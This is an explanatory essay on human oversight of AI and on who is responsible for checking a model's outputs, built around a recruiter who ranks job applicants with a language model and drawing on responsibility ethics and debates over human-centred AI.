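# Human oversight and the user's responsibility for evaluating the outputs of intelligent systems

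## Who evaluates what when a person uses an intelligent system

The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines human oversight of an automated system as having at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. These systems range from simple scoring programs to large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language.

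Researchers have studied human oversight for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). In those fields, the overseers were mostly trained operators. With generative AI, which produces text or images on request, much of the oversight falls to whoever is using it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that companies selling chatbots disclose that the system can make mistakes and recommend that users check the responses. This advice leaves much unspecified, including what checking consists of.

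### The recruiter and the people around her

A recruiter needs to hire someone to plan shifts in her company's warehouse, and two hundred people apply. She gives their CVs and the job advertisement to a language model and asks for a short summary of each applicant and a ranking from best to worst. Then she reads the top of the list and decides whom to interview. This is now an ordinary use. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) describes language models ranking applicants both in large recruitment pipelines and for individual recruiters making one-off decisions.

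The recruiter is the user, the person who acts on a system's output, whether at work or privately. Her employer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use and sets her working conditions, such as how many applications she must get through in a day and whether she may depart from the ranking. The developer, which EU law calls the provider, is the company that builds and supplies the model. An overseer is someone the deployer assigns to monitor the system and intervene when needed, such as a colleague in human resources who samples the rankings every week and has the authority to switch the tool off.

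The applicants don't use the system and may never learn that a model ranked them. Philosophers call the person who performs an action the "agent" and the person it affects the "patient". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes moral responsibility as a link between the two.

*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) states explicitly that the user and the overseer can be different people, though one person can also be both. Gaube and colleagues treat user and overseer as roles and describe a hiring case in which a system scores recorded video interviews from 0 to 100 per cent fit. The hiring manager uses the scores to choose whom to invite, and also looks out for scores that are unreliable because the sound was poor or the transcription software handled an accent badly. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups over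 time, and compliance officers decide whether a reported problem is a fairness problem. Documenting these roles revealed that, with two formally designated overseers, each might leave the job to the other.

When a recruiter uses a chatbot on her own initiative, nobody has been appointed to oversee it and her employer may not know she is using it, so she does whatever evaluation happens.

### Three questions about an output

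Checking an output means judging whether it is correct, whether it fits the purpose, and what acting on it does to people. These judgments call for different knowledge, and an output can pass on one and fail on another.

Correctness is the easiest to picture. If the CV mentions a team of two and the summary changes it to twelve, the recruiter can find the error by opening the CV.

Fitness for purpose is harder to judge than accuracy, because a summary can be accurate in every line and still leave out something essential to the job, such as availability for night shifts. A ranking can also suit a different job, for example by favouring years of management experience when the vacancy is for someone who builds rosters. Comparing the summary with the CV line by line may never reveal these problems, so the recruiter has to know what the job requires.

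Suppose the summaries are accurate and the ranking puts people who could do the job near the top. If the ranking also marks applicants down for gaps in employment, it will push down those who stopped work to raise a child or recover from an illness, and a recruiter who follows it will turn them away. The output is correct and useful to the employer but unfair to some applicants. By contrast, a summary that misspells a university's name is incorrect but probably harms nobody.

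Effects on people are also the hardest of the three to see from a single output. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen language models as hiring screeners, comparing how each treated matched applicants across more than 24,000 paired postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gap. The older bias towards white applicants was also absent from the newer models, which showed either no significant racial gap or a gap of 0.37 to 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants. A recruiter reading two hundred summaries would have little chance of noticing a difference that small. If she had learnt from older audits which group the models disfavour, she would be looking for bias against the wrong group.

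### Approval, monitoring and limits set in advance

A person's role in relation to a system is usually described as "in the loop", "on the loop", or "over the loop" (also called "in command"), but writers use these terms loosely enough to cause confusion. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes replacing the loop metaphor with a test of whether a decision would still come out if the person were removed.

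If the system does not act without the person's approval, the person is a gate. This is review before a decision, as when no invitation goes out until the recruiter confirms it. If the system acts by default but the person can stop or change what it does, she is a switch. This is monitoring with power to intervene, as when the software emails the invitations at six o'clock unless the recruiter holds one back. Both may show the recruiter a similar list and button, but on a day when she is ill, no invitations go out in the first case and all of them go out in the second. An influential older scale of automation places approval and veto at neighbouring steps, levels five and six, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role changes in kind between them.

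Monitoring can also come late. A colleague who reviews the week's rankings on Friday can change how the system handles the next batch, but this does not help the applicant rejected on Monday.

The remaining option is to set limits before the system runs. Someone specifies that it may rank applicants but never reject them, that it must disregard dates of birth, and that it must pass any unusual career history to a person. Baum and Laux count this as control only if people can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits accordingly; otherwise it is just design. They expect such limits to remain workable for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps without approval for each one. Agents may act too fast and too opaquely for anyone to correct them step by step.

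*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the trade-offs of each arrangement. Approving each decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and it degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring for exceptions preserves speed but depends on vigilance, which declines over time. Setting objectives and reviewing overall results works at any volume but detects harm to individuals late. These trade-offs suggest combining the arrangements according to the stakes. In the recruiter's case, that might mean fixed limits on everything the model does, monitoring of the routine rankings, and her personal approval whenever an applicant has asked for adjustments for a disability.

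Someone who clicks "approve" two hundred times without reading contributes nothing, even though the process requires her approval. Baum and Laux would not call her an overseer. To be one, she must be systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and be in a position to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, come at the same weakness from the theory of computation. They model the joint process as an "oracle machine", a machine that pauses at certain points to put a question to an outside source, in this case a human being. They count a question as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and merely stopping the machine does not qualify. This gives them a graded vocabulary:

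- In trivial monitoring, the recruiter can only take the whole ranking or discard it.
- In endpoint action, the model offers several candidate shortlists and she picks one.
- In involved interaction, she goes back and forth with the model, telling it that night-shift experience should count for more and correcting facts as she finds them.

So the obligatory signature that Baum and Laux treat as a gate counts here as trivial monitoring. Their classification tracks whether anything happens without the recruiter, while this one tracks whether her judgement shapes what happens. A company can easily make her approval mandatory while neglecting whether her judgement has any effect. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives the person more chances to catch a problem before the final output. However, the more often her answers can redirect the process, the harder it becomes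 to predict what the process will do or to explain afterwards what it did.

### Responsibility, before and after

Responsibility can be prospective or retrospective. Prospective responsibility is a duty held in advance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a captain, who is responsible for the safety of the ship. Similarly, the recruiter is responsible for giving each applicant fair consideration. Retrospective responsibility means being rightly asked to account for, or take the blame for, what has already happened, as when the ship is on the rocks or a qualified planner has been rejected because the summary omitted a certificate. People usually hold someone retrospectively responsible because that person failed in a duty.

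Blame is narrower. To blame the recruiter is to judge that she did wrong and deserves reproach, as she might if she had rejected a hundred people without opening a single CV. A person or company can have a duty to make amends without being to blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a customer who slips and breaks a vase in a shop. He probably owes the owner something for the vase, though it would be odd to blame him. Similarly, the company may owe a wrongly rejected applicant a second look even if everyone there took reasonable care.

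Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, explains answerability as owing others the reasons that justify what one did; explaining only what caused it is not enough. A recruiter who tells a rejected applicant "The model put you in 143rd place" has given only a cause. A justifying reason would be "The job needs someone who has planned night shifts, and I found no sign of that in your application."

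Kiener also makes the more contested claim that people can owe an answer for harm that was not their fault. If a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own, Kiener holds that the driver still owes the family an answer, because he caused a kind of harm that every driver has a duty to guard against. On this view, a recruiter who checked carefully but missed an error and turned away the wrong person would also owe that person an answer. Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers do not recognise answerability without fault as genuine moral responsibility. Coeckelbergh (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* that the people affected by a decision made with AI may demand reasons for it, so whoever uses the AI needs to understand its output well enough to give them.

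It is fair to praise or blame a person only if two conditions are met, both traceable to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the person could have affected the outcome. If an employer's software discards the bottom 150 applicants before a recruiter sees the list, she does not meet this condition for those 150. The epistemic condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing. The recruiter meets it if she knows that summaries sometimes omit facts.

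Whether ignorance excuses a user who relies on a wrong output may depend on whether the user should have known better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses a man who presses what he takes to be a light switch, starts a treadmill and breaks the arm of the woman standing on it. His ignorance seems to excuse him, but if he overlooked a conspicuous warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that it does not, or not completely. A chatbot's notice telling users to check its answers is similar to that sign, although it is much vaguer about where the danger lies. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) interprets the epistemic condition more strictly. It holds that the person in the loop is responsible for a decision only if they have an explanation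 of the system's recommendation available, which a recruiter given only a ranking would lack.

Coeckelbergh assumes without argument that a machine cannot satisfy either condition, which leaves responsibility with the people who develop and use it. It is harder to decide which of them is responsible, because engineers, data suppliers, managers and the recruiter all contributed to the ranking. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

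### When the system is the more able party

The recruiter cannot count on being the better judge. Current models outperform many of their users on many tasks. *GDPval* (2026) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In September 2025, *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (Axios, 2025) reported that the best model in the comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human experts in 47.6 per cent of blind tests across 220 tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, and most users, unlike the people in that comparison, are not experts in most of what they ask about. A model can read CVs in languages the recruiter does not know and recognise qualifications she has never heard of.

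Evaluation therefore no longer necessarily means that a more able person corrects a less able machine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in 1983, in a paper on industrial automation that the EDPS quotes at length. She observed that firms install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure that it is working. The operator cannot follow the computer's steps in real time and can only judge, at a more general level, whether its decisions are acceptable. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". Chiodo and colleagues raise the same worry about advanced AI models, whose supervisors may struggle to oversee abilities that exceed their own in several fields at once.

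The recruiter can still compare a summary with the CV, even if she could not have written the summary as well or as fast. She may also know that the last planner left because of the night shifts, a fact nobody gave the model.

How she uses these advantages depends partly on habit. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's wrong output or to miss a problem the system did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Her use of these advantages also depends on how she came to know the applicants. Baum and Laux ask whether a person could have reached the same judgement without the system. A recruiter who reads a CV before looking at the ranking already has an opinion to compare with it. If she has read only the model's summaries and one leaves out a certificate, she has nothing to compare it with.

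## Choosing the user's role: human-centred AI theory and its critics

Human-centred AI is the view that AI should extend people's abilities and leave them in control and responsible. The theory is aimed mainly at designers, but it also matters to users, because they have to decide how much of a task to hand over to an intelligent system.

The idea of human-centred AI predates the systems it is now applied to. In the 1980s, a movement for "human-centred systems" formed in British engineering around Mike Cooley, an engineer at the Greater London Enterprise Board, and Howard Rosenbrock, who worked on control systems in Manchester. Karamjit Gill founded the journal *AI & Society*, which gave the movement an outlet, and Cooley set out the case for human-centred systems in its first volume.

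### Why a monitor needs to keep practising

Cooley (1987), in *Human Centred Systems*, argued that a system is sturdier when it draws on people's ability to cope with situations that nobody planned for. Much of this ability consists of tacit knowledge, which a skilled person uses without being able to write it down as rules. Cooley was opposing a common view among engineers that the best system is the one that needs people least, because people are a source of uncertainty and good design reduces uncertainty.

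One of Cooley's examples is the lathe. Factories were replacing skilled turners with numerically controlled machines, whose cuts a programmer describes in symbolic commands. Cooley preferred a method in which the turner programs the machine by moving a joystick or turning a crank while a screen shows the tool cutting the part. The machine does the cutting with either method, but with Cooley's the turner puts his skill into the program and so keeps using it.

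Rosenbrock saw the same choice in design offices. One option is to give designers better ways to use what they know. He built a program of this kind for control system engineers. Its displays let them judge a design's stability, speed of response and sensitivity to disturbances, and suggested improvements. The other option, which Rosenbrock called "a loss of nerve", is to break design down into simple choices that a less experienced person can make. Cooley's example was HARNESS, a program that let architects arrange ready-made building elements and do little else.

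Cooley rejected the idea, still common in advice about AI, of giving the machine the routine work and leaving the judgement to the person. He argued that designers reach a judgement through the material they have gathered, and that nobody can say in advance where the routine part ends and judgement has to come in. Similarly, reading two hundred CVs is dull, but it teaches the recruiter what an ordinary application for this job looks like, so she can notice an unusual one. If she only monitors a ranking, she keeps the authority to object to it but gradually loses the knowledge she needs to object well. She may also object too late. Cooley quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that human criticism of machines "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

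In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2025) quotes a similar worry from a 1998 text on cosmonauts. According to that text, equipment eventually fails, and a cosmonaut who has lost the relevant skills by only monitoring and observing will probably not choose the right procedure when it does.

Cooley's own evidence for the loss of skill was weak. Architects at a British Computer Society meeting reported that colleagues who had used programs like HARNESS for two or three years struggled to find normal design work, because employers regarded them as deskilled. This evidence is second-hand and concerns their reputation rather than their ability. Cooley also described computers as fast, consistent and "totally non-creative", and Rosenbrock thought the human mind was better at recognising patterns and finding new solutions. Neither description fits current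 models. These changes do not undermine the argument about practice, because it depends on what happens to a person who stops doing the work, not on what the machine can do.

### Two dimensions instead of one

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) gave the theory its best-known modern form. He started from a ten-level scale that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, which runs from full human control to full automation. The six levels of driving automation that car makers use follow the same pattern. On such a scale, every step towards automation takes some control away from the person.

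Shneiderman replaced the single scale with two dimensions, automation and human control, each of which can be low or high. A phone camera is high on both. It sets the focus and exposure and corrects for a shaking hand, while the photographer previews the picture, chooses when to take it and can tap the screen to move the focus. He also illustrated all four combinations with one device, a pump that gives painkillers to patients.

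| Combination | Everyday example | Painkiller pump | Applied to the recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low automation, low human control | Clock, mousetrap | A drip bag delivers a fixed amount | A fixed rule: no certificate, no interview |
| Low automation, high human control | Cycling, playing the piano | The patient squeezes a trigger; a lock blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes and caps the total | She reads and compares every CV herself |
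| High automation, low human control | Airbag, pacemaker | The machine chooses doses from body sensors, which cannot register how much pain the patient feels | Software ranks the applicants and rejects the bottom 150 |
| High automation, high human control | Phone camera | The patient squeezes a trigger; software suits the dose to the patient and prevents overdoses; hospital staff watch over hundreds of pumps | The model ranks, and she can change the criteria, open the CV behind any statement and reverse a rejection |

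Designers often aim for high levels of both human control and automation, but not always. An airbag has to deploy before anyone could decide to use it, and a machine that played the piano for its owner would defeat the purpose of learning to play. Shneiderman also expected tasks to need less human control once people understood them well and had standardised the conditions.

Shneiderman warned against both too much automation and too much human control. His example of too much automation is the flight control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. Its designers believed that it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes, which Shneiderman counts as failures of design. His remedy is the interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action. On an aircraft, for instance, the engines' reverse thrust works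 only once a sensor in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground. A recruiter can also have too much control, since she may act on her prejudices if her choice is unrestricted. Software that withholds photographs until she has made a shortlist would be an interlock.

In this theory, a user can have control without approving every step. Shneiderman's simplest illustration is the thermostat. A resident sees the temperature, sets a new one and hears the heating start, and the device then holds the setting automatically. She has control because she understands the state of the system, can tell it what she wants and can change her mind. He therefore asks designers for visible options, prompt feedback and actions that people can take in small steps and undo.

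Shneiderman concedes that researchers still need to develop objective measures of control and automation. Without them, it is hard to establish how much control a given design provides, and a company can call almost any product "high control". The camera example shows only that automation and control can both be high when the user sees the result at once and a mistake does no harm. Other tasks may still require a choice between the two.

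### Tools, teammates and the claim that only people are responsible

In 1997 Shneiderman held a series of public debates with Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wanted software agents that learn a person's interests and take the initiative. Shneiderman wanted people to operate software directly and see what it was doing. A rematch is planned for November 2026 at UIST, a conference on user interfaces. Its announcement, *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents* (2026), declares neither side the winner, saying that touchscreens and dashboards grew out of his approach and that recommender systems and AI copilots grew out of hers.

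Shneiderman argues that computers are not teammates, collaborators or partners, and that designers should stop describing them that way. One reason is that designers who think of a computer as a colleague imitate people instead of exploiting what computers do differently, such as searching huge databases or displaying thousands of items at once. Another is that words affect how carefully people use a system. Critics of Tesla, for example, have suggested that the name "Autopilot" encourages drivers to pay less attention.

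His remaining reason concerns responsibility. In *Human-Centered AI*, slides for a National Academy of Sciences workshop, Shneiderman (2021) wrote, "Only humans are liable, legally and morally". He quoted the maker of a surgical robot, which tells patients that the surgeon, not the robot, performs the surgery by guiding the instruments. *Human-Centered AI*, his essay of the same year in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that automated systems must be designed so that people can anticipate their behaviour, because the people, not the machines, will be responsible for the outcome.

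Shneiderman's case now depends mostly on this last reason, responsibility. In the same essay he also argued that humans are superior because machines lack common sense and fail in novel situations, but that argument has weakened as models have come to match experts on much professional work. The argument from responsibility doesn't depend on human superiority, since a surgeon answers for an operation even if the instrument is steadier than the surgeon's hand. It does leave the problem of many hands unsolved. It also places obligations on designers and employers before it places any on users, because a recruiter who is going to answer for a shortlist must first be given a system she can control.

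In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (March 2026), Shneiderman applies the same reasoning to chatbots. He observes that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles and that most users don't know they exist, because an empty text box shows none of them. He proposes a control panel beside the box, with menus, sliders and buttons for goals, tones and formats. For the recruiter, this might include a slider for the weight of night-shift experience, which would remind her that the ranking depends on a weighting she can change. He believes such a design would also make her responsibility for the result clearer.

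Before the talk he had written to Chirag Shah, a professor of information science, that any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". Shah agreed that the machine has no agency but thought "just a tool" understated what is at stake. Unlike a hammer, the machine can change what its users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn and make it unclear who deserves the credit. Shah preferred "supertool". The choice of word matters because someone who thinks of a model as a hammer will look for mistakes in the output but not for changes in her own judgement.

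Other writers in the field have moved further from the view of AI as a tool. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, restates the theory for systems that can act on their own initiative. Xu treats AI as both a tool and a possible collaborator, and person and machine as one system in which each perceives the situation, interprets it and predicts what comes next. People keep the leading role and the ultimate authority. This describes working with a current model better than comparing it to an appliance does, since a model may well point out a requirement that the recruiter forgot. But ultimate authority is of little use to a recruiter who can no longer follow what is happening, and this can easily occur when she works with an agent.

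### An agent that handles forty applications an hour

Suppose the recruiter's employer replaces the chatbot with an agent that reads applications as they arrive, writes to applicants with questions, offers interview times and sends rejections, processing forty applications an hour. If she has to approve each one, she has ninety seconds to look at the CV, the agent's assessment and the message it drafted. If a fair look takes five minutes, she can review only twelve an hour. Either the other twenty-eight wait, which slows the automation to her pace, or she approves them unread and gives up control. When a person must approve every item, more automation therefore means less human control, as the old single scale assumes.

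The pace does further damage over a working day. Cooley reported experiments from the early 1970s in which an engineer's efficiency at a computer screen fell by 30 to 40 per cent in the first hour and by 70 to 80 per cent in the second. Those figures are not a guide to present-day office work, but a recruiter who has made forty decisions in an hour is unlikely to make the next forty equally well. University of Maryland's *OTTRS Speaker Series* (2026), which hosted a discussion between Shah and Shneiderman, reports that Shah calls the tension between human agency and getting things done by delegating them the "Delegation Paradox".

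The best reply on Shneiderman's behalf is that human control, as he means it, doesn't require a person to approve each action. The patient with the pump decides when to ask for relief but doesn't approve each adjustment of the dose. The lock prevents an overdose whether or not anyone is watching, and staff in the control centre review the records of hundreds of pumps to find faults. An employer could likewise let the agent invite applicants but never reject them, have it hold its messages until the evening, and have it log what it did with each application so that the recruiter can look into any of them. Most of the recruiter's work would then come before the agent starts and after it stops. Cohoon (2026), writing for Berkeley Lab about the design of AI tools, similarly treats control as helping users avoid errors when they plan, carry out and evaluate what the AI does.

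The speed of review is also a choice. Shneiderman notes that in medicine, finance and law, unlike in a skidding car, there may be time to reflect on a recommendation or ask a colleague. The same is true of hiring, where no applicant needs an answer within ninety seconds.

This reply works for much of what the agent does, such as scheduling, but less well for judging people. A lock can prevent an overdose because an overdose is a quantity, but no threshold separates a fair rejection from an unfair one. People reviewing the records will see that applicants with foreign diplomas keep ranking near the bottom, but they can easily miss the one person whose certificate the agent misread. The pump also divides control between the patient and the hospital, which a single axis for "human control" hides. Similarly, a company with an excellent control centre may control its agent well while the recruiter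 whose name is on the letters can change almost nothing.

High control and high automation can therefore coexist at this speed if people can state the limits in advance, someone can still undo an action after reviewing it, and the person accountable for the result is among those in control. When a decision depends on the merits of an individual case, the recruiter has to slow the agent down and accept less automation. Shneiderman allows for this, since he lists staying vigilant and keeping one's skills among the remaining difficult questions.

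### Ryan's five objections

Some critics trace the problem to the word "human" itself. Ryan (2024), in *We're only human after all*, examines twenty texts on human-centred AI using the ideas of the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *The Order of Things*, Foucault argued that "man", as both the student and the object of science, is a recent invention that may disappear. Ryan disputes five claims he finds in the twenty texts.

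One idea in human-centred AI is that people and AI should merge into a more capable hybrid. Ryan objects that this blurs the notion of the human that is supposed to guide development, and that people who cannot or will not merge may come to count for less. The objection applies to authors who describe human and artificial intelligence in symbiosis, but mostly not to Shneiderman, whose theory rests on the difference between people and computers. Still, he hopes that his supertools will turn experts into "SuperExperts", and an employer could come to regard a recruiter who prefers to work without these tools as slow.

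Ryan also denies that AI development currently neglects people. He writes that nobody calls themselves machine-centred, so the theory's proponents are attacking a straw man. He also finds it odd that Shneiderman speaks of a second Copernican revolution that would put people at the centre, since Copernicus is famous for moving them out of it. Ryan is right that nobody uses the label, but Cooley was complaining about a practice, and an engineer can treat human judgement as a disturbance without calling the approach machine-centred. The makers of the 737 MAX surely cared whether passengers lived, yet they built a system into the plane that its pilots had never heard of.

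Ryan also criticises the claim that people ought to be at the centre, arguing that the human implied in the texts is a Western, rational one who welcomes AI everywhere. On Ryan's reading, others have to accept it because the authors treat opting out as hopeless. Cooley is a partial exception. He regarded technology as part of culture and saw no reason why different societies should not have different machines, just as they have different music, although the alternative he had in mind was a European one. Shneiderman does not want AI everywhere. For older people who struggle to clear the table, he suggests a small dishwasher built into the table rather than a household robot.

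Ryan objects to the idea of progress, following Foucault's view that history has breaks and reversals rather than steady improvement. He cites a 2018 survey of 979 technology experts, 37 per cent of whom did not expect AI to leave people better off by 2030. These points count against the optimism of many of the texts but not against their advice. If anything, someone who doubts that AI will bring progress has more reason to want a way to stop AI systems.

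The claim that matters most to users is that more human control reduces harmful bias. Ryan finds this inconsistent because its proponents trace bias to data about people, designers' choices and the way people interpret results, yet propose more human involvement as the cure. Ryan sees the deeper cause as the urge to sort people into categories at all, which extra supervision does not address.

There is no strict contradiction here, since one fallible person can correct another's mistakes, as editors do for authors. But the person who checks has to be able to see the errors that others made. A recruiter who shares the bias in the model's training data will find the model's ranking reasonable, and even an unprejudiced recruiter would miss a small gap between groups. Ryan is therefore right about control that only adds another person to check the output. Shneiderman, however, also asks for bias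 tests, records of past decisions and review by independent bodies, which can reveal patterns that no single user sees. These measures don't answer the point about categories. A company with one vacancy has to choose between applicants, but it doesn't have to rank them all from 1 to 200.

Ryan adds that companies can adopt the phrase "human-centred" with almost no effort, which he calls "human-washing". The lack of agreed measures of control makes this easy. Buyers can guard against it by asking a supplier specific questions, such as whether a user can undo the system's actions and who outside the company has examined it.

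### Vulnerability, politics and hidden work

Two other lines of criticism accept the aim of human-centred AI but want a fuller idea of the human being. In *A Plea for (In)Human-centred AI*, Braun and Meacham (2024) draw on the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard's notion of the "inhuman", which covers sides of human life that the usual picture leaves out, including vulnerability and novelty. They connect these with social recognition and with epistemic injustice, the wrong of not taking someone seriously as a source of knowledge. Shneiderman emphasises mastery, creativity and self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to get things done), which suit the recruiter better than the applicant explaining a two-year gap in her CV. He does consider vulnerable people, since he designed his pump for patients in severe pain, but those patients control the pump themselves. His theory offers much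 less to someone who is vulnerable to a system that another person operates.

*Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (2025) identifies five features in how the leading texts portray the human being: universalism, individualism, instrumentalism, psychologism and exceptionalism. The criticism of individualism matters most directly for users, because individualism makes control look like a relation between one person and one machine. The article contrasts this with the philosopher Hannah Arendt's view that human life is essentially political.

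Shneiderman can answer the charge of individualism. His slogan is "Humans in the group; computers in the loop", and in his essay he prefers meal deliveries by volunteers to domestic robots because the visits bring company as well as food. He has less to say about politics. His groups are colleagues, carers and neighbours who use technology well together, and his oversight bodies certify and inspect, but nobody in these examples argues about whether the system should be there. The older movement of Cooley and his allies took up that question and has the better answer on politics. They worked with trade unions, denied that technology is neutral and wanted to spread decisions as widely as possible. One of their projects was a medical program that would show doctor and patient a range of treatments, so that the two had to talk about the choice.

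Guest objects that the phrase "human-centred AI" is redundant. Guest defines AI as any relationship in which an artefact appears to do some of a person's cognitive work, which includes the abacus and the alarm clock. People are therefore always part of AI, as users and as the workers who make the system function, but the technology hides them. For example, a ranking that seems to come from a machine contains the thinking of the people who wrote the machine's training texts and of those who corrected its answers.

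Guest then distinguishes three forms the relationship can take. In replacement, which is neutral, the person's abilities stay as they were. In enhancement, which is beneficial, the person gains skill, as people do with an abacus. In displacement, which is harmful, the person loses skill or never acquires it, and the work of others disappears from view. The same object can fall into different categories for different users. A calculator saves time for an adult who knows arithmetic, but it stops a child who cannot yet add from learning how.

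This undermines the slogan more than the theory. Human thinking goes into every system, but that doesn't show that any of the people involved can steer it, which is what Shneiderman means by putting people at the centre. Guest's own distinction between enhancement and displacement also resembles Rosenbrock's two paths. Guest adds that which of the two occurs depends on the user as well as the design. A ranking tool may do an experienced recruiter no harm but may keep a trainee from ever learning to read a CV. However, Guest is too pessimistic in holding that it is never clear whether a chatbot's results match what the user wanted. A recruiter can check a chatbot's summary of a two-page CV against the original in a few minutes.

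### Animals and the environment

Human-centred theories may neglect everything that isn't human. An essay in EuropeNow traces the "human" of humanism to a hierarchy in which a rational being uses animals, plants, machines and people it considers less than fully human. Ryan asks whether anything should become more human-centred, given the harm that attitude has already done to the climate and other species. *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* (2026) is more moderate, and argues for a critical form of human-centredness that can deal with both ecological and technological problems.

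Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a second article from 2020, includes environmental protection among the concerns that his approach should encourage. It only mentions the subject, however, and nothing in the two dimensions would show a designer that a well-controlled system was wasting water or electricity. A stronger defence is that one can hold that only people are responsible for what a system does without holding that only people matter, though the word "centred" conflates the two claims. A farmer who uses AI to manage a herd, for example, is the only one who can answer for the results, which include how the cows fare.

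### What each view asks of the user

Cooley and Rosenbrock would have the recruiter keep doing some of the work herself. She might read the first thirty CVs and draw up her own shortlist before she opens the ranking. She would also ask the model for information that helps her judge, such as a table of everyone's shift experience, rather than a verdict. Guest's distinction suggests that she can safely hand over only the parts she could do without the tool and would still be able to do in a year's time. A trainee should hand over less than she does.

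In Shneiderman's view, she chooses her role task by task. She can leave the interview calendar to the software with little checking. For the shortlist, she should insist on being able to see what the model did, change the criteria and reverse the result. If the system allows none of this, she should tell her employer that it is unfit for the purpose. She should not tell an applicant that the AI decided. Xu would let her treat the model more like a colleague and ask it for objections to her shortlist, as long as she still understands the case well enough to overrule it.

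Following Ryan's criticism, she would ask whether she needs a ranking at all, since a summary of how each applicant meets the job's requirements might be enough. She also would not rely on her own review to remove bias, and would ask someone with access to many decisions to look for it. Braun and Meacham give her a reason to read the CVs of people whose lives fit the usual categories poorly before she rejects them. Anyone who extends moral concern beyond people would also consider the system's effects on animals and the environment when deciding whether to use it.

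She cannot act on the Arendtian critique alone at her desk. She would need to discuss with her colleagues, her union if she has one, and the people who apply whether the company should screen applicants with AI and which decisions it should keep out of the system.

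## Deciding whether a user is responsible for an output

Shneiderman claims that only people are responsible for what a computer does, but this does not specify which people. It is easy to hold a recruiter responsible for an error she could have found in two minutes if she had looked. It is harder to decide what responsibility a user has when she acts on an output she could not check.

### A user who cannot check

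Suppose an applicant sends a reference letter in Finnish. The recruiter can't read Finnish, and the shortlist is due at noon. In the model's translation, the applicant, a planner, was often late, but the referee wrote that the applicant often stayed late. The recruiter leaves the applicant off the shortlist.

In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, the computer ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven worried about users in this position. Computers let people do more than they could alone, but he thought users might reach a point where "their cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp". They could then no longer meet others' expectation that a moral person will think for themselves about what is right and account for what they did. He developed the argument in a 1998 chapter, and Emma Rooksby (2009) reconstructs and disputes it in *How to be a responsible slave*. Both were writing about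 expert information systems, which are computers that supply information or advice to people such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

The argument combines two ideas. One is epistemic dependence, a term from the philosopher John Hardwig for having good reason to accept a claim that one cannot assess oneself. Hardwig depended on physicists in this way for the theory of relativity, and the recruiter depends on the model for Finnish. The other idea is van den Hoven's own. An "epistemic niche" is a working environment that meets four conditions:

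- Inscrutability: nobody can inspect or keep track of everything the computers are doing.
- Pressure: the user has to decide, has very little time, and cannot get expertise from outside.
- Error: the system may contain mistakes, from ordinary bugs to a wrong model of the world.
- Opacity: because of the other conditions, the user cannot question the system in the way people question an expert to find out whether he is reliable.

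Van den Hoven calls a user "epistemically enslaved" if she depends on a system that is part of the niche she works in. Such a user lacks intellectual autonomy because she does not know the grounds for the claims she accepts. Without those grounds, she can neither decide for herself what to do nor fully justify her actions to others. Both abilities are part of moral autonomy, so van den Hoven concludes that she is not morally responsible for a disaster that follows. He also holds that she has no choice but to believe the output, since people cannot believe things at will and her training has taught her to treat the system's picture as accurate.

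Van den Hoven still holds that the recruiter has duties. The philosopher Robert Goodin distinguished a task responsibility, such as her duty to see that a shortlist gets made, from a negative task responsibility, such as her duty to see that making it harms nobody. Van den Hoven adds a meta-task responsibility, the duty to see that conditions allow her to fulfil both. At five to twelve she may be unable to do anything about the translation, but on Monday she could have told her manager that she reads no Finnish and asked for a translator or a later deadline. Her enslavement is therefore a partial excuse at best.

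### Dependence, acceptance and discretion

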